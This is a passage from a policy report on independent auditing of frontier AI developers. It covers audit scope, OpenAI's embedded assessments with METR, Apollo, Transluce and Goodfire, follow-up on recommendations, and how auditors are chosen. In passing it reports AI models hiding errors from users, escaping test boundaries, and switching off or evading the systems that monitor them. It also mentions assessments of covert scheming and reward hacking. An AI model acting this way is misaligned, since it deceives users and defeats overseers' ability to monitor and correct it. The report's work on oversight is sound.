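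One way to do this is to divide the audit into a fixed core and a discretionary reserve. Larkspur's auditor might have 2,000 hours, 1,600 for checks that every developer undergoes and 400 for leads such as the engineer's note. The auditor could not take hours from the core to pursue a favourite topic, and would have to explain in the report how it used the reserve. Readers could compare Larkspur with Harrow on the core and treat the other findings as extra information. Larkspur would also know roughly what the audit would cost.

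Deciding what belongs in the core is harder. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standard safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify. She worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. This is a good reason to keep unproven tests of AI deception out of the core, or at least to revise them often. It applies less to test dates, access to model weights or who approved a release, which auditors can check with ordinary records and interviews.

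Larkspur and its auditor may still disagree about whether a lead is worth pursuing. Brundage and colleagues propose rapid escalation and independent mediation for these disputes, so that a developer cannot stall until the audit ends. If the auditor runs out of hours before answering a serious question, it should put that question in the report. Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary could then order an extra assessment of a very large developer.

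## Scopes negotiated between developers and evaluators

Before 2028, no state or federal law will require an American AI developer to admit an auditor. Until then, evaluators can examine only what a developer agrees to show them, and the two sides negotiated repeatedly over that access in 2026.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting independent evaluators with employee-level access in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day that his company would do so too. The evaluators would work inside each company as embedded assessors.

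Ten days later, OpenAI explained what it wanted from assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts. Much of the document concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence in a safety case is sound, whether training rewards deception, and whether OpenAI's staff followed the safety case's conditions. This last check is close to a compliance audit. OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and the right to request redactions.

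On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing its own commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls". That promise is much easier to keep than Altman's, because an independent assessment can still cover very little.

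### Three weeks inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had already tried embedded work at OpenAI, each sending one researcher from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA, OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers worked under escort on OpenAI devices, which never left the premises.

Evaluators examined the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide many of their actions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so their findings may not apply to the current system.

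OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted, so readers can't tell whether the summary leaves out something important.

METR had obtained better publication terms earlier in the year. In its February–March report on internal AI use at four companies, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The July pilot gave METR deeper access to one system but less freedom to describe what was missing. Developers may want more control over publication when they show evaluators more sensitive material, though METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future.

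METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June from outside the company. It used the model through an API, along with a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. Its information about OpenAI's practices came from the company's updated answers to a questionnaire. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, this is roughly an AAL-1 assessment. The July pilot was closer to AAL-2 in depth, but it covered only one subject and lasted three weeks.

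OpenAI also decided how much time researchers had on site. Mother Jones reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days. OpenAI then invited them back twice. Without those invitations, their investigation would have ended after a third of the time they eventually needed.

### The four agreements of November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a research lab that studies the behaviour of AI models. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model's network.

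OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and the assessors' announcements, which the newsletter thezvi quotes at length, describe different terms for each group of assessors. In the table, "reinforcement learning" means training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward when a model attempts tasks. "Reward hacking" means earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

| Assessor and duration | Question | Access | Contact with staff | Publication |
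|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo: six people for four months | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | Selected models, including unreleased ones and copies saved during training; relevant code, training data and monitoring records | Staff selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
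| METR: one training run, with a second assessment under discussion | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misaligned behaviour that its own tests missed? | Copies of the model saved during the run, records of its attempts at tasks, and monitoring records | Unclear | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | Selected models, the tests and their results, and safety case documents | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Findings, but no results about models that only OpenAI uses |
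| Goodfire: ongoing collaboration | What is happening inside models during training, and how can OpenAI correct it? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unclear | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI discovered GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. An outsider who sees only the finished model might never find those instructions. John Steidley of the research group Palisade similarly says in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* that a model may do well on a test of whether it resists shutdown, but only someone with the training data can tell whether its developer trained it to pass that test.

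METR has the most freedom over how it works. Within the chosen training run, it can set its own priorities and change its experiments as it learns more. But it can't follow a lead into another run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. For example, engineers at a hypothetical developer, Larkspur, might have relied on an unreleased model since January. If the agreed period ran only from October to December, an assessor could truthfully report that the model never tried to subvert the company during internal use, without having examined the rest of that use. Apollo has promised to publish its limitations, including the questions it could not assess, so a careful reader of its reports should be able to spot such a gap.

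Goodfire's researchers will help OpenAI find and fix problems, which could make the models safer. This work is hard to call an audit because their main task is not to tell outsiders whether OpenAI meets any standard. thezvi compares it to contract work.

Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's tests, which outsiders need to know, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If a test worked well on released models but failed on a stronger internal one, the public would hear only about the success. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* does at least set out the conditions under which its staff will work.

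### How this compares with employee-like access

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that none of the four assessors can use Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging tool, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. An OpenAI employee can read the company's internal messages and ask a colleague on another team what went wrong last week.

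Apollo, one of those two, can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches an Apollo assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an assessor has to know whom to ask for. In the last section, Larkspur's auditor learned about the unreleased model from an engineer's note. If Larkspur had left that engineer off the list of approved staff, the auditor would have had no reason to request an interview, and the engineer could not have contacted the auditor without the company knowing.

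OpenAI also bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. There is a reasonable case for this, because an employee can be mistaken, and a financial auditor would also look for evidence beyond a manager's word. But OpenAI controls most of the other evidence. If an employee says that the company skipped a test and the test records fall outside the agreed scope, Apollo can't confirm or publish the claim. It can still report that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

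The redaction terms are better than those of the July pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, so readers will know roughly how much they are taking on trust, even though they can't check the missing evidence.

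As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which is the most important omission. In September, OpenAI wanted assessors to examine whether its teams followed the conditions of their safety cases. Transluce will see some safety case documents, but its job is to judge the tests. METR could find misaligned behaviour in a training run without learning whether managers had promised to stop the run if that happened.

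Dividing an audit among specialists makes gaps in its scope more likely. Goodfire's interpretability researchers can answer questions that Transluce's staff can't, and OpenAI says it wants several assessors with diverse expertise. But if each group has its own narrow subject, nobody is responsible for noticing issues that none of them covers. A lead assessor with a small budget for examining those issues could help a great deal.

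### The dismissed researchers

Three of the strongest critics were safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators. thezvi reports that the stated reason for the dismissals was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration.

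Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalls that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside assessors bargaining for small improvements in access and scope. He says he asked colleagues why the assessors had to bargain when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. WXPR quotes Korbak calling Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

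The published terms support the former employees' main complaint. The terms exclude internal messages and most of the employees, which no reasonable definition of employee-like access would do. Having just lost their jobs, the former employees may be inclined to see the worst in the company, and outsiders cannot settle whether they shared information improperly.

The dismissals, whatever the reasons for them, could also make the assessments less useful. Engineers on the approved list now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute about sharing information with outsiders, so they may answer only the exact question an assessor asks. Access clauses can do little about this, but a clear written rule on what staff may tell assessors would help.

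### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic acted on its pledge in October, when it gave six METR researchers what it called employee-level access to assess risks from its AI. If that description is accurate, METR had broad access to Anthropic in October but access to only a single training run at another company in November. Readers could not fairly compare the two sets of results, since METR might report more problems at Anthropic simply because it could look in more places, making Anthropic look worse for having been more open.

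Anthropic also asks outsiders to review its risk reports, which assess the dangers its models pose. These reviews are much narrower in scope. Jurkovic and colleagues, for example, had only Anthropic's internal report to work from.

A review like this starts from the company's account, so it is good at catching weak arguments but poor at catching omissions. If Larkspur's risk report left out its unreleased model, a reviewer who read only the report could find every argument in it sound. The embedded researchers should be able to catch such an omission, so a developer could benefit from using both, with reviewers testing the report's reasoning and embedded researchers looking for relevant facts it left out.

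### The case for limited access

CNA reports that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, and the evaluator METR works with several companies that compete directly with each other.

Developers can also protect secrets without narrowing the scope. The July pilot used escorts and company devices, and OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols for embedded assessors. In other industries, a cool-off period delays a person's move to a competitor. With protections like these in place, a developer needs a more specific reason than commercial sensitivity to withhold a safety record from an assessor. If the record would be useful to rivals, the developer can require the assessor to read it on site.

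Outside testing can also be dangerous. In August, OpenaAI (2026) disclosed that two testing partners had identified incidents in which a model went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Evaluators sometimes lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, and a mistake in the setup can then affect other people's computers. This is a strong argument for controlling where and how outsiders run models, but it has little bearing on whether they may read messages or interview staff, since neither gives a model a chance to escape.

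OpenAI has replied to its critics that there are no settled norms for embedded assessments yet. It calls the agreements a first phase and, in a statement to NPR carried by WXPR, said it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Apollo Research offers a more detailed version of this argument. Developers have little reason to give evaluators deep access to training until the evaluators have reliable methods for assessing it, but evaluators can't develop those methods without the access. Apollo proposes expanding access gradually, from testing copies of the model saved during training, to inspecting the training data, to reviewing the training process itself. Its agreement with OpenAI already includes the first two, well beyond what METR had in its June test. Apollo calls the agreement an ambitious first step but maintains that a truly independent assessment needs the same access as an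 employee.

This argument explains a cautious start on new scientific questions, such as whether training encourages a model to deceive. It is weaker for simple questions about conduct. Checking whether Larkspur ran its promised test before a release requires no new science, and a developer could allow that check in the first week.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the largest developers, holds that outside assessments should be fit for purpose. OpenAI similarly says in its announcement that some investigations need long on-site work with sensitive systems, while others need only a released model or public documents. This is sensible up to a point. An assessor testing whether a chatbot gives useful answers about biological weapons does not need the company's payroll records, and giving every assessor access to everything would waste time and increase the risk of leaks.

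The weakness of the Forum's principle is that someone has to choose the purpose first. If Larkspur asks an evaluator to test its released model, access to that model is fit for purpose, and the unreleased model never comes up. A developer can use the principle to decide how much access a question requires, but not which questions to allow. Critics of the November agreements mostly object that OpenAI left questions out, so the principle doesn't address their main objection.

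thezvi takes a middle position, that the agreements are welcome because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but that they break Altman's promise. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whom the newsletter quotes, also considers them reasonable collaborations if they lead to wider ones. The plans for next year give some grounds for hope. OpenAI and Transluce intend their second assessment to include more models and information on how test results influence decisions to release a model. That would bring Transluce much closer to auditing the company. OpenAI and METR have yet to agree on the scope of their second assessment, however, and either side can still walk away.

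### What a legal right of access would change

All these arrangements are voluntary, so they are weak evidence of what will happen when the law compels an audit. OpenAI signed its agreements under intense public pressure after the Hugging Face attack. ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued the company the same week, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A developer under less pressure might have offered assessors less, and one hiding a serious violation might have offered nothing.

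A statutory auditor would start with much stronger rights of access. The Illinois Act entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. If Larkspur's engineers had used internal messages to discuss skipping the biological test, the auditor could demand those messages, because they would be good evidence of whether Larkspur followed its framework. Larkspur could insist that the auditor read them on its premises, but it could not limit the audit to models and months of its choosing. The auditor also would not have to spend the first weeks bargaining, as the assessors Balesni saw at OpenAI did.

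The Illinois audit would also fill the largest gap in the November agreements, because the auditor's main job is to check whether the developer keeps its commitments. But it might not cover much of what METR and Apollo are studying. A framework must describe how the developer manages the risk that a model gets around oversight during internal use. If Larkspur promised in its framework to review its monitoring records every month, the auditor would check that the reviews took place. The auditor would probably not examine whether the training process had rewarded deception unless Larkspur had promised to look into it. Lawmakers who want answers to such questions will need something besides a compliance audit, and evaluators are currently working out how to answer them in voluntary assessments.

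The negotiated terms are better than the Illinois statute at handling disputes. OpenAI's protocols include a process for resolving disputes with assessors, while the statute has none for disagreements over access. The process may favour the developer, which helped to design it, but it gives an assessor a way to pursue a complaint before the engagement ends.

Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions would also be a useful addition to the Illinois Act. The Act requires the developer to describe and justify what it removes from an audit report, but gives the auditor no explicit right to comment on the public version. If Larkspur removed the paragraph on its unreleased model as a trade secret, its justification might make the omission sound trivial. With a right to comment, the auditor could correct that impression in one sentence without revealing anything about the model.

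## Re-examining earlier recommendations or covering new ground

Every audit after the first starts with a list of fixes the previous auditor recommended. The new auditor can check whether the developer made them or examine parts of the company that nobody has looked at yet, but rarely has time to do both thoroughly.

Without follow-up, outsiders have only the developer's word that it fixed anything, as with the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI in July 2026. A developer can also change its written procedures without changing what its staff do. Suppose Larkspur's first auditor recommended that graders stop counting partial answers as refusals in the biological test. Larkspur could rewrite its grading manual in a day, but if the graders kept counting partial answers as refusals, the test would be as misleading as before.

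However, an auditor who only follows up on earlier recommendations will miss whatever the first audit missed. If that audit covered only Larkspur's released model, a second audit could re-test every recommendation and still not examine the stronger model that engineers use internally. Transluce's planned second assessment of OpenAI leans towards covering new ground, as it should include more models.

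### What the American laws say about earlier findings

The Illinois General Assembly included nothing in the audit clause about following up on an auditor's recommendations the next year, so the developer doesn't have to respond to them and the next auditor doesn't have to read them.

The next auditor can still choose to follow up on last year's recommendations, and the right to see unredacted documents should cover last year's audit report. If Larkspur announces that it has fixed its grading, the auditor can check whether that claim violates the ban on misleading statements. If Larkspur broke its framework last year and is still breaking it, the new auditor should report the breach again.

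The silence matters most for recommendations that would prevent a future breach. Suppose Larkspur always runs its tests on time, but only because one careful engineer remembers to. The first auditor recommends software that blocks the release of any untested model, and Larkspur ignores the advice. The second auditor finds that every test took place. The yearly assessment of internal controls should uncover the weakness again, but the report need not mention that Larkspur has known about it for a year.

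The compliance audit in the federal FRONTIER Act has the same gap. The bill requires much more follow-up in the adequacy review, where the developer must respond to the IVO's recommendations and the IVO then judges the response. The IVO's opinion covers actions that the developer "has taken or intends to take", so a convincing plan could satisfy the IVO before the developer has fixed anything.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill has two ways to catch a plan that comes to nothing. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to evaluate whether the developer carried out the recommended corrections. The IVO must also file a supplemental report within seven days of determining that:

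- its earlier finding of acceptable risk mitigation is no longer valid;
- the corrections it recommended would no longer be adequate; or
- something the developer told the Under Secretary in response to an earlier report is no longer accurate, or is materially misleading.

The developer then has seven days to reply to the IVO, which has another seven days to judge the reply. Both documents must reach the Under Secretary within 21 days of the developer receiving the supplemental report. A developer that misrepresents its fixes to the Under Secretary also risks a fine of up to $1 million a day.

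These are strong powers, but they depend on someone suspecting a problem. The bill's list of contents for the six-monthly report does not include the status of earlier recommendations, though the Under Secretary could add this by rule.

California's AB 1405 has even less on the subject. In the text that CalMatters provides, the auditor must keep the evidence behind the results for at least ten years, but no later auditor has to ask for it. The law also bars auditors from evaluating their own work, including any control they "materially designed" for the client. An auditor who told Larkspur to grade partial answers more strictly could presumably check the grading later, but not if that auditor had written the new grading manual. Auditors therefore have a reason to specify the result they want and leave the design to the developer.

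### How other auditors handle earlier findings

Auditors of American government programmes follow *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), issued by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. When planning a performance audit, the auditor asks managers which earlier audits bear on the current objectives and whether they have carried out the recommendations from those audits. The auditor uses their answers to judge risk and decide how much to re-test, and must evaluate the corrective action on any earlier finding that is significant to the current objectives.

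Under this rule, auditors need to follow up only on earlier recommendations that relate to the subject of the new audit. If Larkspur's second audit concerned the security of its model weights, the auditor would check the old security recommendations but would not have to revisit the grading manual. The rule limits the work of follow-up, but a recommendation can go unchecked for years if nobody audits its subject again.

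Private certification runs on a fixed cycle. A company can hire a certification body to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certificate normally lasts three years. According to the accreditation body IAS (2021), the auditors must return for a "surveillance" audit within 12 months of the certification decision and at least once in each calendar year after that, except in years when the certificate comes up for renewal. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation board, reproduces the rules for each stage:

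1. Before granting a certificate, the certification body verifies that the client has corrected every major nonconformity, meaning a serious failure to meet the standard. For a minor one, it only has to accept the client's plan.
2. Each surveillance audit reviews what the client did about the previous audit's nonconformities. It also covers complaints, internal audits and any changes, but it need not examine the whole system.
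3. The renewal audit looks at the system as a whole, along with the reports of the surveillance audits.
4. If the certification body can't verify the correction of a major nonconformity before the certificate expires, it may not extend the certificate.

For AI, the surveillance report must cover both the resolution of earlier problems and significant changes since the last audit. The client has a strong incentive to argue that a failure is minor, because a plan to fix it costs much less than a verified correction.

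If a client persistently fails in one part of its certified activities, the certification rules also require the certification body to exclude that part from the certificate. Larkspur could therefore fail on internal use year after year and still hold a valid certificate that no longer covered internal use. This isn't possible under the Illinois Act, because the legislature fixed what the audit covers.

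Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that receives anything other than a "positive" audit opinion has one month to adopt an audit implementation report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe any other measures it has taken to correct the violation. The platform sends this report to the regulators and publishes it within three months of receiving the audit. The next auditor must consider information from previous audits when assessing risk but need not re-test every promised measure. An Illinois developer could voluntarily adopt the same practice, since it must publish most of the audit report anyway.

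The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator that inspects auditors of listed companies, uses secrecy as a reward. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private unless the firm fails to fix the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. In 2011 it published criticisms of Deloitte from a 2007 inspection, the first time it had done this to one of the four largest firms.

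A deadline with an automatic penalty would be useful for AI, but the PCAOB's version has two drawbacks. Larkspur might replace its main model several times in 12 months, and the public would never hear about a serious weakness that Larkspur fixed in month eleven. Illinois would also have to change its law to offer the same confidentiality as a reward, because the law makes developers publish their audit reports.

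On a much larger scale, the United Nations has faced the choice between following up on earlier recommendations and covering new ground. In its Universal Periodic Review, which began in 2008, governments examine each other's human rights records roughly every four or five years. The government under review says which recommendations it accepts and "notes" the others. Since the second cycle began in 2012, the Human Rights Council has asked reviewers to focus on whether governments have implemented the recommendations they accepted and on what has changed since their previous review.

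That division is sensible, but a government can reduce the follow-up it faces by accepting fewer recommendations. If the next auditor checked only the recommendations Larkspur had accepted, Larkspur would have an incentive to accept only those that were easiest to carry out. The EU's rule is better here because a platform that rejects a recommendation still has to address the violation.

### How often organisations carry out recommendations

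GAO's own figures are among the best available. In most recent years, federal agencies had carried out 70% to 80% of its recommendations within four years. GAO allows four years because, in its experience, agencies rarely carry out recommendations they have left longer than that. UPR Info, a non-profit that follows the UN reviews, reported in 2014 that states had at least partly carried out about 48% of recommendations midway to the next review.

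These numbers aren't directly comparable, because GAO and UPR Info allowed different amounts of time and UPR Info counted partial implementation. GAO also has the backing of Congress, while no one can compel a government to follow the UN's advice. But both numbers suggest that a large minority of recommendations are not implemented, even when the organisation knows that someone will follow up. No such rate exists for frontier AI, because no developer has yet been through a mandatory audit.

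When such figures do appear, they can mislead. An auditor can raise the rate by recommending easy changes. Larkspur would update an out-of-date contact list within the week but might never carry out a recommendation to delay its next launch. A developer can also satisfy a recommendation without reducing the risk. When PwC criticised Facebook's control over phone makers, Facebook replaced that control with an easier one, and a checklist of open findings might well have recorded the matter as resolved.

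### Dividing 1,000 hours

Suppose Larkspur's second audit has a budget of 1,000 hours, smaller than in the earlier example, and the core compliance checks take 600. The first auditor made 12 recommendations, four of them serious. Re-testing each one takes 40 hours, because the auditor has to check whether the fix works. For the grading recommendation, that means regrading a sample of answers and comparing the results with Larkspur's. Re-testing all 12 would take 480 hours, but the auditor has only 400 left.

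The auditor could instead re-test the four serious recommendations and two of the other eight, chosen at random. This takes 240 hours and leaves 160 for a new area, such as the unreleased model.

Now suppose that Larkspur claims to have carried out all eight minor recommendations but did not carry out two of them. The auditor can choose two of the eight to re-test in 28 ways, and 15 of those pairs contain neither false claim. The auditor therefore has a 13 in 28 chance, about 46%, of catching at least one. The next table shows how that chance changes if the auditor re-tests more or fewer recommendations.

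| Minor recommendations re-tested | Hours on all follow-up | Hours left for a new area | Chance of catching at least one false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 240 | 0% |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 25% |
| 2 | 240 | 160 | 46% |
| 3 | 280 | 120 | 64% |
| 4 | 320 | 80 | 79% |
| 5 | 360 | 40 | 89% |
| 6 | 400 | 0 | 96% |

Each re-test takes the same 40 hours but adds less than the one before. The first raises the chance of catching a false claim by 25 percentage points and the sixth by seven. Later hours in the new area probably add less too, since the first few interviews are likely to reveal the most obvious problems. So it would usually be a mistake to spend all the spare time on either. At Larkspur, where the unexamined area is the company's strongest model, two re-tests seem about right. If the first auditor had already caught Larkspur making false claims, four would be more sensible.

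The auditor should draw the random sample only after Larkspur has said which recommendations it carried out. If Larkspur knew in advance which two recommendations would be checked, it could carry out those and ignore the other six. Random selection also gives Larkspur less reason to persuade an auditor to call a serious weakness minor, because it might have to prove the fix anyway.

If one of the two re-tests exposes a false claim, the auditor has good reason to doubt the remaining six, but re-testing them would take 240 hours and only 160 are left. The auditor could re-test four and abandon the new area, or report all six as unverified and move on to the new area. The second option seems better if the auditor explains bluntly in the report why nobody should rely on Larkspur's word.

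The auditor could save time by reviewing only the paperwork for the six untested recommendations. At five hours per recommendation, this would take 30 hours and leave 130 for the unreleased model. The certification rules allow auditors to verify some corrections this way. The paperwork would show if Larkspur had never attempted a recommendation, but not if graders were ignoring a new grading manual.

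The problem gets harder in the third year. If the next auditor re-tested two more of the eight, the chance that the audits had caught at least one false claim would reach 79%. But the second audit will have added new recommendations, so the list will keep growing unless auditors can close old items. Some of the old items will concern models that Larkspur has retired. Before closing one of these, the auditor should check whether the replacement model has the same weakness, since companies often reuse filters and test procedures.

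### Four rules and a fast-changing developer

A law could let the auditor decide how to divide an audit between earlier recommendations and new ground, or it could set a rule. The main options for a rule are mandatory follow-up, themes that rotate each year, reviews triggered by new models or incidents, and conclusions that expire.

Suppose Larkspur's first audit ends in January, and the following year is eventful:

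- In February, Larkspur retrains its graders, as the auditor recommended.
- In April, it releases a model that can operate laboratory software, which its 100 written requests do not test.
- In July, an internal model switches off part of the system that monitors it.
- In October, managers take away the head of safety's power to delay a launch.

The next regular audit begins the following January. The table shows what each rule would achieve on its own, leaving aside the core compliance checks.

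| Rule | February fix | April model | July incident | October change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory follow-up | Re-tested in January | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Rotating themes, with internal use as this year's theme | Missed | Missed | Examined in January | Missed |
| Reviews triggered by releases and incidents | Missed | Examined within weeks | Examined within weeks, if Larkspur reports it | Missed |
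| Conclusions that expire | Not tested | Old conclusion lapses, but nobody tests the new model | May lapse, depending on its conditions | May lapse, depending on its conditions |

Mandatory follow-up is the only one of these rules under which auditors reliably learn whether the graders changed their habits. That may matter less by then, because the old test is inadequate for the April model. Follow-up is most valuable for recommendations that still apply when the model changes, such as those about who can stop a launch or how staff grade dangerous answers.

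Rotating the themes guarantees that auditors eventually reach every part of the company, including parts where nothing has visibly gone wrong. But with five themes and one audit a year, an area could go four years without close attention. If the order were public, Larkspur would also know which records to tidy up. Choosing themes by risk, with an occasional random choice, would reduce both problems. The PCAOB already selects most of the audits it inspects by risk and some at random.

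Triggered reviews deal best with the events that make AI developers unusual. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident or a substantial modification to a very large developer's model. But these assessments aren't automatic, so a busy or reluctant official could let the April release go without one.

How the law defines the trigger also matters. The federal bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, while Illinois counts only a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. Illinois doesn't use incidents to trigger audits, but if legislators added such a rule and kept that definition, a model that escaped and attacked another company's servers without hurting anyone would not trigger an audit as a loss of control. Auditors should examine near misses like this because the company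 can learn from them before serious harm occurs.

Developers could avoid a release trigger by dividing one large update into ten small ones. The Under Secretary, who would write the federal criteria for a substantial modification, could prevent this by counting all the changes since the last review together. But a trigger that is too sensitive would put a company that changes its models every week under permanent investigation, and Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to changes. A triggered review should therefore cover only the conclusions that the change affects. Even then, two 80-hour reviews would use up the 160 hours that Larkspur's auditor had saved for a new area, so triggered reviews need a separate budget.

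### When should a conclusion expire?

Letting audit conclusions expire takes little effort and protects people who rely on an old report. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certification specify the conditions on which it rests, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and define which changes are material. After a material change, the certification would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had looked again. A simpler version gives each conclusion a fixed end date. Brundage and colleagues point to aviation, where an organisation must seek an amendment to its certificate if its activities change enough that it no longer meets the requirements.

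Under this rule, Larkspur could not use January's result to advertise April's model. But an expired conclusion does not show whether the new model is dangerous. Customers' contracts sometimes depend on a certificate, but in Illinois nothing depends on having a valid audit conclusion, so its expiry puts little pressure on the developer.

Legislators also need expiry rules much more for adequacy reviews than for compliance audits. An adequacy finding, such as "Larkspur's safeguards keep the risk acceptably low", can suddenly become false. A compliance finding, such as "Larkspur ran its promised tests in 2028", stays true however often the company changes its models, although it gradually becomes weaker evidence of what the company is doing now. The supplemental reports in the FRONTIER Act already roughly follow this distinction.

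It is difficult to decide what counts as a material change. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how much a model's capabilities should change before an auditor has to look again, and some changes emerge gradually. A fixed end date is cruder but harder to dispute. For Larkspur, a conclusion about the biological test might lapse after six months or at the next substantial update, whichever came first. A conclusion about governance might last a year, unless the company changed who could stop a launch before then.

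### A rule that leaves room for judgement

Fixing in law how auditors divide their hours between follow-up and new ground would be a mistake. A rule that they must spend 40% of their time on follow-up would waste weeks at a company with two trivial findings, and might be far too little at one with 30 serious ones. An auditor who has seen the company's records is better placed to decide.

Legislators could require every audit report to list each earlier recommendation, say whether the developer claims to have carried it out, and state how the auditor knows, whether from the company's word or from a check such as regrading 50 answers. The list would take a few hours to prepare and would show readers which fixes nobody had verified. Auditors could still examine something new, but they would have to publicly disclose what they had left unchecked. Developers might reasonably object that a long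 list of unverified items looks like a list of failures, but they could respond by publishing their own evidence.

In Illinois, the list would also help the Attorney General, who could quickly see that Larkspur had ignored the same warning three years in a row. Legislators could consider the list when they receive the state emergency management agency's annual report, which is first due by January 2029 and must include any changes the agency recommends to the Act.

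## How choosing and paying the auditor affects scope

Under the Illinois and California laws and the federal FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor and can hire a different one next time. Even an auditor who is free to choose between following up on old recommendations and examining new areas still has to win next year's contract. A developer can therefore get a narrow audit without asking anyone for a false finding.

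Suppose Larkspur invites three firms to bid for its yearly Illinois audit. The first proposes 2,000 hours to rerun the 100 biological requests and interview engineers about unreleased models. The second proposes 1,200 hours to regrade a sample of Larkspur's own test answers. The third proposes 500 hours, mostly to read records. Larkspur picks the third because it is cheapest, and the auditor truthfully reports that the test record shows one useful answer in 100. But Larkspur's staff had miscounted, and either of the other firms would probably have found the error.

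Larkspur's managers may not have wanted a weak audit. But the losing firms have learned that they lose work by offering to look harder, and next year they may bid 500 hours too. If the winner's staff find a note about an unreleased model a few weeks before Larkspur decides whether to rehire the firm, they have a reason not to pursue it, and they can tell themselves that it falls outside the plan.

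Larkspur can't remove internal use from the list of audit subjects. But the Illinois General Assembly set no minimum number of hours or tests, so the choice of auditor mostly affects how deep the audit goes.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on these incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state's Pollution Control Board. Auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

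Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the Board on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They left about half under the old arrangement and changed four things for the rest, which they chose at random:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
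3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
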